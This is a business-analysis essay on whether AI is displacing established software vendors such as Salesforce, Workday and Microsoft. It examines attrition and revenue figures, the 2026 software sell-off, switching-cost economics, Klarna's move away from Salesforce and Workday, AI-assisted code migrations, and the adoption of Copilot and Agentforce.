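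Even the last column slightly overstates Salesforce's underlying growth. Exchange-rate changes added about two percentage points between February and April. In the latest quarter Salesforce also completed its purchase of Fin, a customer-service start-up. In August it expected Fin and Contentful, another company it was buying, to bring in $200 million by the end of January. If $80 million of that arrived before November, growth without any of the three would be about 8 percent. Salesforce has since agreed to buy two more software companies, Braze for about $5.6 billion and Cresta for $2.7 billion, so its underlying growth will be harder to work out.

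Growth of 8 or 9 percent is modest for a software company, but Salesforce was growing about that fast before the 2026 panic over AI. Salesforce attributed most of the increase in its subscription revenue between February and April to new customers, upgrades and additional subscriptions, and did not consider pricing a significant factor.

On 26 August 2026 Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, claimed that attrition was "near its lowest level ever". Earlier figures show only a small decline. MarketBeat's *Salesforce Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024) put attrition at slightly above 8 percent in late 2024, and its *Salesforce Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) put it at about 8 percent a year later. In February 2026 Robin Washington, who runs the company's operations and finances, again gave a figure of about 8 percent and said it was in line with recent trends, according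 to MarketBeat.

In August Washington described attrition as near a record low, but neither she nor Benioff gave a percentage in their prepared remarks. Attrition may have fallen well below 8 percent or barely changed. It almost certainly had not jumped, because executives who misled investors about it would risk being sued. The claim is therefore good evidence that customers were not leaving in unusual numbers by the summer of 2026, but weaker evidence that they had become more loyal.

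Even so, 8 percent attrition means Salesforce has to replace roughly $3.5 billion of its about $43 billion in subscription revenue each year before it can grow. Some of that revenue may well be lost to AI, but the company doesn't break attrition down by cause.

In the same remarks, published as a transcript by Salesforce (2026), Benioff reported that contracts had become longer for both new business and renewals. Longer contracts lower attrition because fewer customers are free to leave in any one year, so lower attrition doesn't necessarily mean that customers like the product more. But customers who expected to replace Salesforce with AI next year would hardly sign up for longer. Benioff also told analysts that most of the chief executives he meets have not started to transform their companies with AI. That helps to explain why they haven't left, but they could still leave once they start.

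He also claimed that the number of seats had grown over the year in Salesforce's sales and service products and in Slack, its messaging tool, but he didn't say by how much. The service seats matter most because customer service is where even Reid Hoffman thought companies might cut staff. If AI agents were already replacing large numbers of support workers at Salesforce's customers, the number of service seats should have fallen first.

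Salesforce invited one customer to speak on the call, David Friedberg, who runs the plant-breeding company Ohalo. He had dropped all of its "vertical" software, meaning products made for a single industry, and his staff now build their own with AI coding tools. He had also abandoned another vendor's CRM. He built his own CRM over a weekend but found that maintenance, user accounts and security took far more work than he expected, so he bought Salesforce. One employee set it up in under a month with the help of AI tools.

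Friedberg is a friend of Benioff's, his company is by his own account one of Salesforce's smallest customers, and vendors naturally pick guests who flatter them. The most believable part of his story is therefore the part that doesn't help Salesforce's argument, which is that his company threw out a whole class of paid software because it could write its own. His company also chose Salesforce over a rival CRM, which shows that vendors can still lose customers to other vendors rather than to AI. Salesforce has also taken some customers from ServiceNow, including the security company McAfee, with a newer product for IT departments. ServiceNow's accounts would not distinguish those losses from losses to AI.

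### The 2026 software sell-off

Investors were much gloomier about software companies than the companies' accounts suggested. Software shares fell from January to April 2026, in what the press called the SaaSpocalypse. In early 2026 Anthropic released add-ons that let its Claude Cowork assistant do legal, sales and other office work, and investors began to sell shares in companies whose products did similar work. They feared that AI agents would deal with customers from start to finish, and that Salesforce would become a database for the agents to search, much as Satya Nadella had suggested.

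Sonnenfeld, Tian and Henriques (2026) estimated in *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn’t* that software companies had lost about $2 trillion in value in the year to late August. Salesforce's shares were then down roughly 20 percent since January and 40 percent from their high. The three writers, all at Yale, argued that investors had panicked, and their article reads in places like an advertisement for Salesforce. A large estimate of the losses suits their argument, so the $2 trillion is best taken as a rough figure.

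A share price reflects what buyers expect a company to earn in the future, so it can fall a long way while sales are still rising. Suppose a company will pay its owners $10 a share over the next year, and investors want a return of 10 percent a year. If they expect the payments to grow by 5 percent a year indefinitely, the share is worth 10 ÷ (0.10 − 0.05), or $200. If they lower that expectation to 2.5 percent, the share is worth 10 ÷ (0.10 − 0.025), or about $133, which is a third less even if the company has lost no customers.

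Something like this seems to have happened to Salesforce. Between February and April, in the middle of the sell-off, its revenue was 13 percent higher than a year earlier, or about 9 percent without Informatica. The sell-off reflected investors' forecasts about the years ahead. Those forecasts deserve some weight because investors risked real money on them, but like the predictions of 2023, they don't show that displacement had happened.

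In March Salesforce bet against the forecast by borrowing $25 billion to buy back its own shares. It paid an average of about $176 per share and expected to retire at least 14 percent of its shares. Because the buyback reduced the number of shares, Salesforce's earnings per share rose 13 percent between August and October even though its net income fell 2.5 percent.

The rebound began in May, with interruptions. In July IBM's shares had their worst day ever, falling 25 percent. According to Sonnenfeld and colleagues, several large clients had moved money from IBM's products to computer memory, which the building of AI data centres had made scarce and expensive. About a third of the deals that IBM seemed to have lost closed within weeks. AI hurt IBM here without replacing any of its software, because companies buy hardware and tokens from the same technology budget as software.

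Salesforce's share price turned around with its August results. Axios' *Software stocks make a comeback* reported that the shares rose 22.6 percent on 27 August. A State Street fund that tracks about 130 software and IT companies rose 5.2 percent the same day, to a record high. Salesforce's rise only recovered earlier losses. A share that loses 20 percent and then gains 22.6 percent stands at 98 percent of its starting price (0.80 × 1.226). Salesforce was still about a quarter below its earlier high.

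The quarter that set off the rally had the slowest sales growth in the table, excluding Informatica, but investors were reacting to signs about the future. The value of new contracts, minus those lost, was growing at its fastest rate in four years, and Salesforce had announced a product that combines its software with Anthropic's Claude. According to Axios, investors took this as a sign that AI would complement Salesforce's business. Benioff said that nine of the ten leading AI companies use Salesforce and Slack, and that their spending had risen 435 percent in a year. If the companies that make the models haven't built their own CRM, other businesses are unlikely to find it easy to build one.

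### Winners and losers in December

On 2 December 2026 Salesforce, Snowflake and C3.ai reported results for the quarter to the end of October, and investors reacted very differently to each.

Salesforce's quarterly revenue of $11.63 billion beat the expected $11.47 billion, yet its shares fell more than 10 percent in after-hours trading. Wheatley (2026), in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*, attributed the fall to the company's outlook. Salesforce expected revenue of $12.14 billion to $12.29 billion for the next quarter, below the $12.34 billion analysts had hoped for. The middle of that range is only about 1 percent short of the analysts' figure. But the range implies growth of 8 to 10 percent, and the purchase of Informatica will no longer lift that rate much, because Salesforce had already owned it for nearly all of the same quarter a year before.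 In August Washington had told investors that growth excluding acquisitions was on track to speed up in the second half of the year, but the forecast showed little sign of this.

Snowflake stores and analyses companies' data and charges mainly for usage. Its revenue rose 43 percent to $1.74 billion. Faisal (2026), in *Snowflake Product Revenue Jumps 45% to $1.68B*, reported that product revenue growth had sped up for the fourth quarter in a row, to 45 percent from 29 percent a year earlier, as customers ran more AI work on their data. The shares rose about 8 percent in after-hours trading.

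Snowflake's net revenue retention was 129 percent, according to Yang (2026), in the Chinese-language *Snowflake 2027财年Q3营收增长43%至17.4亿美元*. This means that customers it already had a year ago now spend 29 percent more on average, so most of its growth probably comes from them and not from new customers. But growth in the revenue customers have contracted for but not yet used slowed from about 30 to 21 percent, and the gross margin on its products fell from 76 to 72.6 percent. In 2023, RBC's analysts predicted that margins would fall, but the fall so far is much smaller than the 15 points they thought possible.

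C3.ai's sales fell even though it sells AI applications to large companies. Its revenue fell about 29 percent in the second quarter of 2026, to roughly $53 million, after falling 25.5 percent the quarter before (StockStory, *C3.ai (NYSE:AI) Posts Q2 CY2026 Sales In Line With Estimates*, 2026). In that earlier quarter, it lost $1.88 from operations for every dollar of revenue. C3.ai also withdrew its fiscal 2027 forecast because it was moving to a new product, C3 Code, and could no longer predict its sales well (EconoTimes, *C3.ai Withdraws Fiscal 2027 Full-Year Guidance as SueWallSt Investigates Potential Claims*, 2026). By the middle of the next day, its shares had fallen 11.7 percent from that morning's opening price (24/7 Wall St., *C3.ai Drops 11.7% After Filing Q2 2027 Earnings With the SEC*, 2026).

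The company that sold AI did worst. The one that did best holds its customers' data and earns more each time an AI system reads it, and the one that charges mostly by the seat was in between. These results don't fit the idea that AI companies rise while older software companies decline, but three companies in one quarter can't prove much, and C3.ai's troubles may be its own. If the pattern holds across more vendors, a vendor's pricing may matter as much as whether AI can copy its product.

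### Signs that some displacement has begun

Salesforce's slowing growth is evidence on the other side. Its revenue grew 18 percent in the year to January 2023 and now grows at about half that rate. Part of the slowdown is arithmetic, because the same dollar increase is a smaller percentage of a larger total. Revenue rose by about $4.8 billion in the year to January 2023, and the company expects a similar rise in the year to January 2027, with help from acquisitions in both years. But a company in a healthy market would hope for larger increases each year, and Salesforce hasn't clearly achieved them.

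The weakness also varies by product. In February, according to MarketBeat, Washington reported continued weakness in Salesforce's marketing and commerce products and disappointing results from Tableau, its data analysis tool. Customers may have decided they needed these products less because general-purpose AI models are good at writing marketing copy and turning data into charts, or they may equally have been cutting their marketing budgets. By August Washington saw early signs of a recovery in marketing, but thought it was too soon to call them a trend. Salesforce also reported less demand for the large, multi-year projects in which its consultants help customers rebuild their systems.

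Sales of AI products don't yet make up for much of this. Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building AI agents, was bringing in about $1.5 billion a year by August, or a little over 3 percent of the company's revenue. From that quarter on, Salesforce also counted other AI products in the figure, so some of the figure's growth comes from this change.

Ramp's payment records, which are harder to dispute than a chief executive's claims, show newer vendors gaining share in some categories of software. Displacement would produce this pattern, but newer vendors can also gain share without taking customers from established ones. If 100 companies all use the same established CRM, and 20 new companies open and split evenly between it and a start-up's product, the established vendor's share falls from 100 to about 92 percent even though it has gained ten customers and lost none. Ramp's customers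 probably also switch software more readily than most. The figures suggest that established vendors are losing some of the next generation of customers, which is a slower threat than losing present ones but could be just as serious in the long run.

In July 2026 Gartner forecast a larger shift, with AI agents putting $234 billion of spending at risk by 2030, about a fifth of the market for SaaS business applications. Unlike most of the displacement forecasts of 2023, this one has a date, but it will still be hard to check. Spending can be at risk for years without moving, and some of it may move to agents sold by the established vendors.

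If those vendors lost all of the exposed spending in equal parts over four years, which is the worst case, they would lose about 5 percent of their revenue a year on top of their ordinary attrition. Salesforce, for example, loses about 8 percent a year and still grows by 9 percent, so it must be adding about 17 percent a year from new customers and extra sales to existing ones. If it kept adding that much, losing 13 percent instead of 8 would cut its growth to about 4 percent. That would hurt its shareholders, but Salesforce would still be selling more software in 2030 than it does today.

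## Switching costs: why customers keep the software they have

Salesforce loses only about 8 percent of its subscription revenue a year, although its customers can choose among many competing products. Economists attribute this kind of loyalty partly to switching costs. In *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, Paul Klemperer (2005) traces these costs to investments specific to one seller, which a buyer would have to repeat with another. A company that has trained 1,000 people to use Workday has made such an investment, because much of that training would be useless with a rival product.

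Sellers know this, so they offer new customers low prices and charge more once leaving has become expensive. In the simplest models, the early discounts exactly offset the later high prices, so the buyer loses nothing overall. Most models predict that switching costs raise sellers' profits, but Klemperer found little convincing evidence from real markets and had to rely on a few laboratory experiments. Farrell and Klemperer (2007) add in *Coordination and Lock-In* that locked-in customers may not change suppliers even when another becomes more efficient. A newcomer that uses AI to write software cheaply could therefore offer a much better price and still win few customers from established vendors.

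Newcomers have a better chance with companies that haven't bought software yet. Klemperer describes a "fat-cat" effect, in which a seller that has many locked-in customers and charges everyone the same price keeps that price high, because it earns more from existing customers than it would gain by attracting new ones. Newcomers can then undercut it. This would explain why a16z advises start-ups to sell to newly formed companies, and it fits Ramp's finding that newer vendors are gaining share in some categories.

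### When it pays to switch

A customer that cares only about money should switch when

(P − N) × [1/(1 + r) + 1/(1 + r)² + … + 1/(1 + r)ᵀ] > C + qL

P is what a customer pays each year for its current software and N is what it would pay each year for the replacement, so switching saves P − N a year. T is the number of years of savings the customer counts. The discount rate, r, adjusts for money saved later being worth less than money saved now. At 10 percent, a dollar saved a year from now is worth about 91 cents today. C is the one-off cost of switching, q is the probability that the migration fails, and L is the loss if it does, for example because orders go missing. The total expected cost of switching is C + qL.

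Suppose a customer pays $1.0 million a year and a competitor offers a replacement for $0.4 million. Switching would cost $1.5 million, and a 10 percent chance of a failure costing $3 million adds $0.3 million on average, so the savings must be worth more than $1.8 million. At a 10 percent discount rate, three years of savings are worth about $1.49 million, so a customer that counts only those years stays, even though the replacement is 60 percent cheaper. Five years of savings are worth about $2.27 million, so a customer that counts all five switches. If AI halves the $1.5 million switching cost, the total falls to $1.05 million, and three years of savings are enough to justify switching.

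A three-year horizon can be reasonable. AI products change so quickly that a company may doubt whether this year's replacement will still be a good choice in 2031, and if it isn't, the company may never get the later savings.

The current vendor can make the same calculation. If the customer looks three years ahead, the vendor could raise its price to about $1.12 million before the customer had a reason to leave. Once AI halves the $1.5 million switching cost, that limit drops to about $0.82 million, so the vendor has to cut its price by 18 percent to keep the customer. Cheaper switching could therefore cost established vendors a lot of money even if few customers left.

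### What the cost consists of

Moving data to new software is harder than copying files because two products rarely describe the same thing the same way. One CRM might treat a customer's five offices as a single account, while another might treat them as five. Somebody has to decide which records match, remove the duplicates and check the result.

Changing business software can be hard even without changing vendors. SAP, a German company whose ERP software many large firms run, wants its customers to move to a newer platform and plans to reduce support for the old one in 2027. Yet only 37 percent of its roughly 35,000 customers had even licensed the new platform by mid-2024, according to a Gartner figure cited by the consultancy BCG (2025). In a 2025 survey by SAPinsider, a publisher for SAP customers, 62 percent of organisations named high project cost as a barrier to moving, 55 percent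 named the project's length, and 43 percent considered their systems too complex to move to one version of the new product. SAPinsider blames years of custom code, undocumented exceptions and workarounds in the data. Moving to a competitor would presumably be harder still.

The customer also has to rebuild the connections between the old product and the other software it runs. A change at Google illustrates how far such connections can reach. Google identified things such as users and advertising campaigns by 32-bit numbers, which run out at about 2.1 billion, and wanted to use longer ones. Developers had to find every program that read or stored the number, including programs that had copied it under another name. Doing this by hand took around two years for a single kind of ID, according to *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025). Google owned all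 the code, whereas a company that replaces its CRM depends on connections that other vendors wrote and control.

Vendors can also change the rules for these connections. In April 2026, SAP published a policy that requires its endorsement for AI-driven access to its systems (Bain, 2026). SAP may have good security reasons, but the policy could also give it some control over the AI tools customers want to use to move data elsewhere. Klemperer mentions older allegations that IBM and Microsoft deliberately made their products incompatible with competitors' products.

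Most of the cost of retraining is staff time. If 1,000 employees each need two days to learn a new product, and a day of their work costs $400, the company spends $800,000, more than half of the $1.5 million in the example. A product that people can operate in plain language might cut the two days to a few hours, which would reduce the cost of switching more than any improvement in moving data.

Contracts discourage switching because a customer that leaves early usually has to pay both vendors. If the customer in the example had two years left on its contract, it would pay the old vendor $1.0 million and the new one $0.4 million in each of those years. Its savings over five years would be worth only about $0.54 million, against $2.27 million if it moved at renewal, so it should wait. *Why that $2 trillion software stock wipeout didn’t derail the AI bull* (Edwards, 2026) reports that J.P.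 Morgan analysts told clients during the software sell-off in February 2026 that multi-year contracts and high switching costs gave vendors a "significant buffer against near-term displacement". Their argument is very strong for the three to six months they were discussing, but it weakens as contracts end.

Auditors and regulators may also ask a company who changed a payment record, when, and who had permission to see it. A company that replaces its finance software therefore has to prove that every balance and permission transferred correctly, and it may have to keep the old records readable for years, even if the new product has better AI.

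Finally, the new vendor may disappear. If a start-up has a 5 percent chance each year of closing or dropping its product, the chance over three years is about 14 percent. If the customer then had to spend the $1.5 million again, this risk would add about $0.2 million to the expected cost of choosing the start-up. An acquisition can also undo the customer's choice. When Salesforce acquired Fin this autumn, companies that had picked Fin over Salesforce's customer-service software became Salesforce customers again.

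### Building instead of buying

A company can also leave its vendor by writing its own software. N in the formula is then the yearly cost of running and repairing that software, which AI coding tools have reduced less visibly than the cost of writing it. Suppose a company pays $300,000 a year for a product and AI agents build a copy for $20,000. If the copy needs a full-time engineer at $200,000 a year and another $100,000 a year for hosting and security checks, the company saves nothing.

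A copy of a program can quickly fall behind the original. In a recent experiment, AI agents took a little more than three weeks to rewrite curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, turning its 185,000 lines of code into 340,000 lines in another language, Rust. Meanwhile, the original's maintainers fixed a little over 200 bugs, and none of the rewrites had those fixes. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, made this comparison in a November 2026 post that Willison quotes, and expected to fix another 200 within a month. Business software also needs updating whenever a tax rate, a privacy law or a connected product changes. The owner of a copy could have agents make the fixes, but somebody would still have to notice what needed fixing and test the result.

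In *Klarna Claims AI Will Replace Workday*, the human-resources analyst Josh Bersin says that many companies much bigger than the payments firm Klarna tried to build their own business software and went back to vendors. He also questions whether companies should put their best engineers on mature products such as human capital management (HCM) and customer relationship management (CRM) software. The investor Tomasz Tunguz compared building a CRM with AI on a budget of $10 million a year to funding a start-up. He thought it could force a company to rethink how it works, but warned about the continuing cost.

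Much of what customers pay for, such as data protection and audit trails, is more than a model can write in an afternoon. Bain pointed out in 2023 that vendors handle these in layers outside the language model. This kind of work made David Friedberg give up the CRM he had built.

Bain also reported that larger companies were more likely than smaller ones to build their own language models, but even they were more likely to buy than build. This is weak evidence about business software, since training a language model takes far more money and expertise than writing an internal application. It also predates useful coding agents. McKinsey's forecast that in-house building would stay "relatively muted" for three to four years extends to 2027 or 2028, so it could still prove right.

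Small teams are the most likely exception. In November 2024 Sam Lessin said his venture firm was using Google's NotebookLM, an AI tool for asking questions about documents, in place of a CRM. A venture firm has few staff and few deals to track, and it doesn't need to send thousands of orders a day to a warehouse.

### What Klarna did

Klarna, a Swedish bank best known for letting shoppers pay later, drew wide attention when it broke with its software vendors. In late August 2024 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told investors that it was dropping Salesforce and Workday. Morgan, in *Klarna-Salesforce-Workday Partnership Called Off Amidst Major Gen-AI Overhaul*, reported that Klarna believed AI would let it replace them with equivalent systems.

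After Klarna stopped using Salesforce, Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, asked where Klarna now kept its data and how it complied with regulations. "What is his institutional memory?" he said of Klarna's chief executive, according to ITPro's *How is he doing this?*. Benioff had an interest in making the move look reckless, but any auditor would ask much the same questions.

In December, Klarna confirmed to Mitchell (2024), in *Klarna Didn’t Replace Salesforce & Workday with AI*, that it had stopped using Workday and Salesforce's CRM. It had moved its staff records to Deel, another SaaS product, and replaced the CRM with a mix of other vendors' products and its own software. It still used Salesforce's Slack. A spokesperson said "AI, standardization, and simplification" had together let Klarna shut down several SaaS vendors. Klarna also said that, as a licensed bank, it had good processes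 for handling personal data. It declined to explain publicly how it had replaced each function, so outsiders can't compare the cost with that of the subscriptions it gave up.

Siemiatkowski went further in March 2025. "We did not replace SaaS with an LLM," he wrote, adding that storing CRM data in a large language model "would have its limitations". Klarna had instead built internal systems with products such as Neo4j, a graph database, which stores records together with the links between them (a customer, her purchases and her complaints, for example). In Runtime's *Why Klarna chose graph DBs to shed SaaS*, Emil Eifrem, who runs Neo4j, said Klarna moved data from a great many SaaS applications into graph databases. It then used language models to build an application in which employees can ask questions about the data in plain language. Eifrem was describing a success for his own product,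 but his account agrees with Siemiatkowski's.

According to ITPro, Siemiatkowski said Klarna had set out to connect its scattered knowledge, and that dropping many SaaS products was a side effect. He did not think Salesforce was finished or that other companies were likely to follow.

Klarna replaced two of the best-known SaaS vendors, but it replaced Workday with a competitor that sells much the same kind of product. AI played a larger part in replacing Salesforce, though Klarna also needed a database, engineers and other vendors' products. Sonnenfeld and colleagues argue that nobody can simply move customer data out of Salesforce and into a language model. Siemiatkowski would agree about the language model, but Klarna still moved its data out of Salesforce.

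By February 2026, Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski sounded more radical about AI, though he was more cautious about how fast customers would adopt it. The notes to his 20VC podcast interview, *Klarna CEO* (2026), list falling switching costs as the real threat to SaaS and mention that he had changed his mind about the speed of adoption. According to the summary in Stellar Moments' *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski* (2026), he expects AI to make it easy to move data between systems, but thinks people overestimate how fast large companies adopt new technology. He also recommends that companies build software only where their own data gives them an advantage, and buy the rest.

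### Can AI make leaving cheap?

Companies have begun to measure how much AI speeds up migrations, and the reported savings are large. At Google, three developers used a language model to complete 39 migrations in twelve months, lengthening more of the company's ID numbers. Software found the places that might need changing, the model rewrote the files, and automatic checks discarded any version that broke the program or its tests. Ziftci and colleagues report that the model wrote 74 percent of the code changes. The developers estimated, without a controlled comparison, that they had saved half the time. In *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?*, Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues (2025) also found that AI made it easier to start such projects, which matters because many companies never begin.

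*Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) describes another migration, this one of software test files. Developers accepted about 87 percent of the AI's code unchanged, and the main bottleneck was the time people needed to review it.

At Bloomberg, the financial data company, AI also produced code changes much faster than people could check them, and on a larger scale. *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI could reduce the work of worthwhile but never urgent upgrades enough for them to get done. The system proposed 2,333 changes to other teams' code. At least two months later, the teams had accepted 729, and most of the rest had received no answer. The team behind the system estimated that the accepted changes still saved well over a thousand person-days, and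 some teams that rejected a proposal later did the upgrade themselves.

| Migration | Result | Did the company leave a vendor? |
|---|---|---|
| Google's ID numbers (Ziftci and colleagues) | 39 migrations in a year, in an estimated half of the usual time | No |
| Software-testing files (*Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering*) | 5,359 files in three months | No |
| Bloomberg's C++ build system (Corchero and colleagues) | Teams accepted 698 of 2,039 changes (34%) | No |
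| Bloomberg's Python packaging (Corchero and colleagues) | Teams accepted 31 of 294 changes (11%) | No |
| Cursor's website | Three days and $260 | Yes |

Bloomberg's system could build and test each C++ project before asking anyone to review the changes. With the Python programs, a mistake might appear only when the owners used the program, so they carried the risk and were slower to accept changes. Replacing a CRM looks more like the Python case. Even if every record arrives intact, the finance department might find in January that a report it runs once a year no longer works. But Bloomberg's upgrades had no deadline, and a company that stood to save $600,000 a year would probably find the time to check.

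Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, is the only company in the table that left a vendor. In December 2025 its employee Lee Robinson moved the company's website off Sanity, a content management system (software for storing and editing a site's text and images). Cursor's *Refactoring Legacy Codebases* reports that the move took $260 and 344 requests to AI agents, saved weeks, and did not interrupt the site. The $260 excludes three days of a vice-president's time, and the account is also an advertisement for Cursor. Even so, the migration was cheap enough to count as evidence against high switching costs.

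In *You should never build a CMS*, Sanity's Knut Melvær accepted many of Robinson's criticisms. But, as dri.es' *AI flattens interfaces and deepens foundations* recounts, he pointed out that Cursor still needed version control, user permissions and a structure for its content, and had only spread them across other services and custom code. Cursor could manage this because its staff write code. A marketing department whose staff don't write code would have found the new arrangement much less convenient. A website's text is also far easier to check than a payroll.

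For the $1.0 million customer, AI would only have to cut the $1.5 million migration cost by about a fifth to make moving worthwhile over three years. If writing code and converting data account for less than a fifth of the cost, even making them free would not justify moving unless AI also made testing and training cheaper. A hurried migration could also cancel the benefit. If AI halved the migration cost but raised the chance of failure from 10 to 25 percent, the customer would be slightly better off staying.

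Customers who expect migration to get cheaper also have a reason to put it off. The customer with the five-year horizon gains about $0.47 million by moving today. If AI will halve the $1.5 million migration cost within a year, waiting until then and saving for only four years is worth about $0.77 million. So rapid progress in coding agents could keep a customer with its old vendor for now, even though it makes a later departure more likely.

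Cheaper migration also helps established vendors take customers from each other and from start-ups. For example, AI tools sped up Friedberg's own move to Salesforce.

Some customers use AI to do part of a product's work without migrating. The Information's *Why the SaaSpocalypse Isn't Over For Workday* reported that some Workday customers already use AI agents this way, and that AI might limit Workday's growth even though it seemed unlikely to replace the product completely. These customers can keep their records in Workday and still buy less from it at the next renewal.

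## How established vendors added AI to products customers already used

Customers can get AI without switching software when their vendor adds it to products they already use. An office worker may find an assistant in her email program after her employer signs much the same renewal as last year. Gartner's John-David Lovelock expected most companies to adopt generative AI this way. Microsoft and Salesforce have both tried adding AI to their products on a large scale, with mixed results.

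### Why a weaker assistant can win

Suppose an insurer wants an AI tool that summarises emails and drafts replies, and a start-up makes the best one. The start-up must pass the usual security, legal and purchasing checks. Microsoft already passed them when the insurer first bought its email and office programs. The insurer may still review a new Microsoft feature, but it doesn't have to repeat the whole process.

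The tool also needs access to the insurer's emails, calendars and files, which Microsoft already stores. Over the years the insurer has set which employees may open which files, and a Microsoft assistant can apply those permissions directly. An outside tool that did not apply them might show a clerk the directors' salaries.

The existing vendor can also bundle, or sell several products together for less than they would cost separately. For example, the insurer might value the start-up's tool at $40 a month per employee and have to pay $25 for it, a gain of $15. If it values Microsoft's tool at only $30 but can add it at renewal for $10, it gains $20, so it chooses the weaker tool.

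Approval work matters most for small purchases. If approving a tool takes $60,000 of staff time, that adds $25 per user per month in the first year for 200 users, but only 25 cents for 20,000. Having already been approved therefore protects Microsoft well against a start-up that wants to begin with one department, but poorly against OpenAI or Anthropic selling to the whole company.

Microsoft has used bundling before, when it added its messaging program, Teams, to its Office subscriptions at no extra charge. Slack complained to the European Commission in 2020. In September 2025 Microsoft committed to selling versions without Teams at a lower price, but by then Teams had far more users than Slack.

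### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft began selling its Copilot assistant to large companies in November 2023 as an add-on to Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. Copilot could build on the contracts, data and permissions these customers already had in place, but it cost an extra $30 per employee per month.

Sales were slow at first. Microsoft had 15 million paid Copilot seats in January 2026, more than two years after the launch. By July it had over 30 million, and it had added more than twice as many in the latest quarter as in the one before (Microsoft, 2026). *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) reported 470 million paid Microsoft 365 seats in October, so about one in sixteen had Copilot.

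Microsoft doesn't publish Copilot's revenue. Thirty million seats at the full price of $30 a month would bring in $10.8 billion a year, about 3 percent of the company's sales, but large customers usually negotiate discounts. In 2023, analysts imagined revenue of $14 billion a year, assuming that a tenth of corporate customers would buy Copilot, so they weren't far off on price and may only have been early on the number of buyers.

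Bundling may have contributed to Copilot's recent growth. In spring 2026 Microsoft launched E7, a plan that combines Copilot with its most expensive existing office plan, extra security software and a system for managing AI agents. The accounting firm EY adopted it for 400,000 employees. By October, E7 had millions of paid seats, according to Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). But Copilot also improved during those months, so it is hard to say how much of the growth came from the bundle.

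Several of the largest buyers of Microsoft's Copilot, including EY, KPMG, Capgemini and Infosys, also earn fees by helping other companies install Microsoft's products, so they have reasons to buy it even if their own staff care little for it. NHS England, which is giving Copilot to 505,000 staff, and Volkswagen, which plans to give it to more than 330,000, are better evidence of ordinary demand.

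Seats are also a poor measure of use, since an employer pays for a seat whether or not anyone uses it. Microsoft says a customer has "high usage" when more than 80 percent of the customer's users are active in a month, and someone who asks one question a month would presumably count as active. In October Microsoft reported that daily users had grown more than fivefold in a year but, as Millward (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, it did not disclose how many there were.

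Studies of Copilot's benefits disagree. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors that a trial at NHS England saved staff an average of 43 minutes a day, but did not say how the trial had measured this. In a British government trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants estimated that they saved 26 minutes a day. Britain's Department for Business and Trade evaluated Copilot over the same months. Its staff liked the tool and saved some time on writing, but the evaluators found no robust evidence that this made the department more productive. Data analysis in Excel was slower and worse with Copilot.

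An employer can discount the favourable estimates heavily and still think the price reasonable. Saving 43 minutes a day adds up to about 14 hours a month, worth some $430 if an hour of an employee's time costs $30. A tenth of that would cover the $30 monthly fee.

Some employees have preferred ChatGPT to Microsoft's Copilot. Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that the drug company Amgen had bought Copilot for 20,000 employees, but that thirteen months later staff were using ChatGPT. Many had got to know it at home. At the consultancy Bain, about 16,000 employees had ChatGPT and around 2,000 used Copilot, mostly with Excel. Bain is a partner of OpenAI, so its example is weaker evidence than Amgen's.

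These cases show that a vendor can get its assistant installed without getting people to use it, which limits the argument for bundling. But Amgen's employees did use Copilot for some work in Outlook and Teams, and the company kept its Microsoft subscription. The cases are also more than a year old. Nadella said in July 2026 that users' satisfaction scores had doubled in three quarters, which suggests that the scores were fairly poor when Amgen's staff were choosing.

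### Agentforce

Copilot mostly helps employees while they work, but Salesforce's Agentforce, launched in October 2024, lets companies build agents that do some of the work themselves. A shop's agent might read a customer's complaint, look up the order in Salesforce, check it against the refund rules and issue the refund. The shop already keeps these records and rules in Salesforce, whereas a start-up would have to connect to them first.

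Salesforce charged for work from the start, initially at $2 per conversation. In May 2025 it added a price of 10 cents per action, such as looking up an order, so a simple enquiry that takes three actions would cost 30 cents. By August 2026 customers could pay per user, per agent, by usage or by results, according to Millward (2026), in *Salesforce CEO Benioff Says ‘Apps Are Not Dying’*.

Salesforce had signed 9,500 paid Agentforce deals a year after launch, according to Constellation Research's *Salesforce delivers strong Q3 as Agentforce, Data 360 surge* (2025). Salesforce claims more than 150,000 customers, so at most about 6 percent had paid for Agentforce, and fewer if some had signed more than one deal. The deals were also small, averaging about $57,000 a year. That average is based on the investor website Alpha Spread's figure of $540 million for Agentforce's annual recurring revenue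 (the yearly value of its current subscriptions) at that time.

Growth has been fast since then, but Salesforce has made it harder to track. Its August 2026 figure of about $1.5 billion included AI products it had not counted before. In December it gave no separate AI figure, after publishing one for four quarters (Faisal, 2026, *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters*). It also now reports revenue under two headings, one of which is "Agentforce Apps". Salesforce (2026) justified the change by describing Agentforce as embedded in every application, but the heading also covers ordinary sales and service products, so it gives little indication of what customers pay for AI.

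In December, Salesforce reported that its AI agents and features completed 7.2 billion tasks in the quarter, against 4 billion in an earlier period by the same measure, according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026). At August's rate of revenue, that comes to roughly 5 cents a task. The estimate is crude, since some customers pay by the seat and some tasks probably cost them nothing extra. If use is growing much faster than revenue, that would explain why a company might prefer to report use rather than revenue.

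Existing customers seem to buy more once they have started, which gives an advantage to vendors that already have a contract. Miguel Milano, Salesforce's president, said in August that half of new bookings came from customers who wanted more credits, and that these sales closed faster than the first one.

### From seats to usage

Salesforce and Microsoft still earn most of their software revenue from per-user subscriptions, and AI agents could reduce the number of users. Suppose an employer pays $100 a month for each of its 100 support workers to use a vendor's help-desk software, or $120,000 a year. If an AI agent lets 60 people do the work of 100 and the employer closes the other 40 accounts, the vendor's annual revenue from that employer falls by 40 percent, to $72,000.

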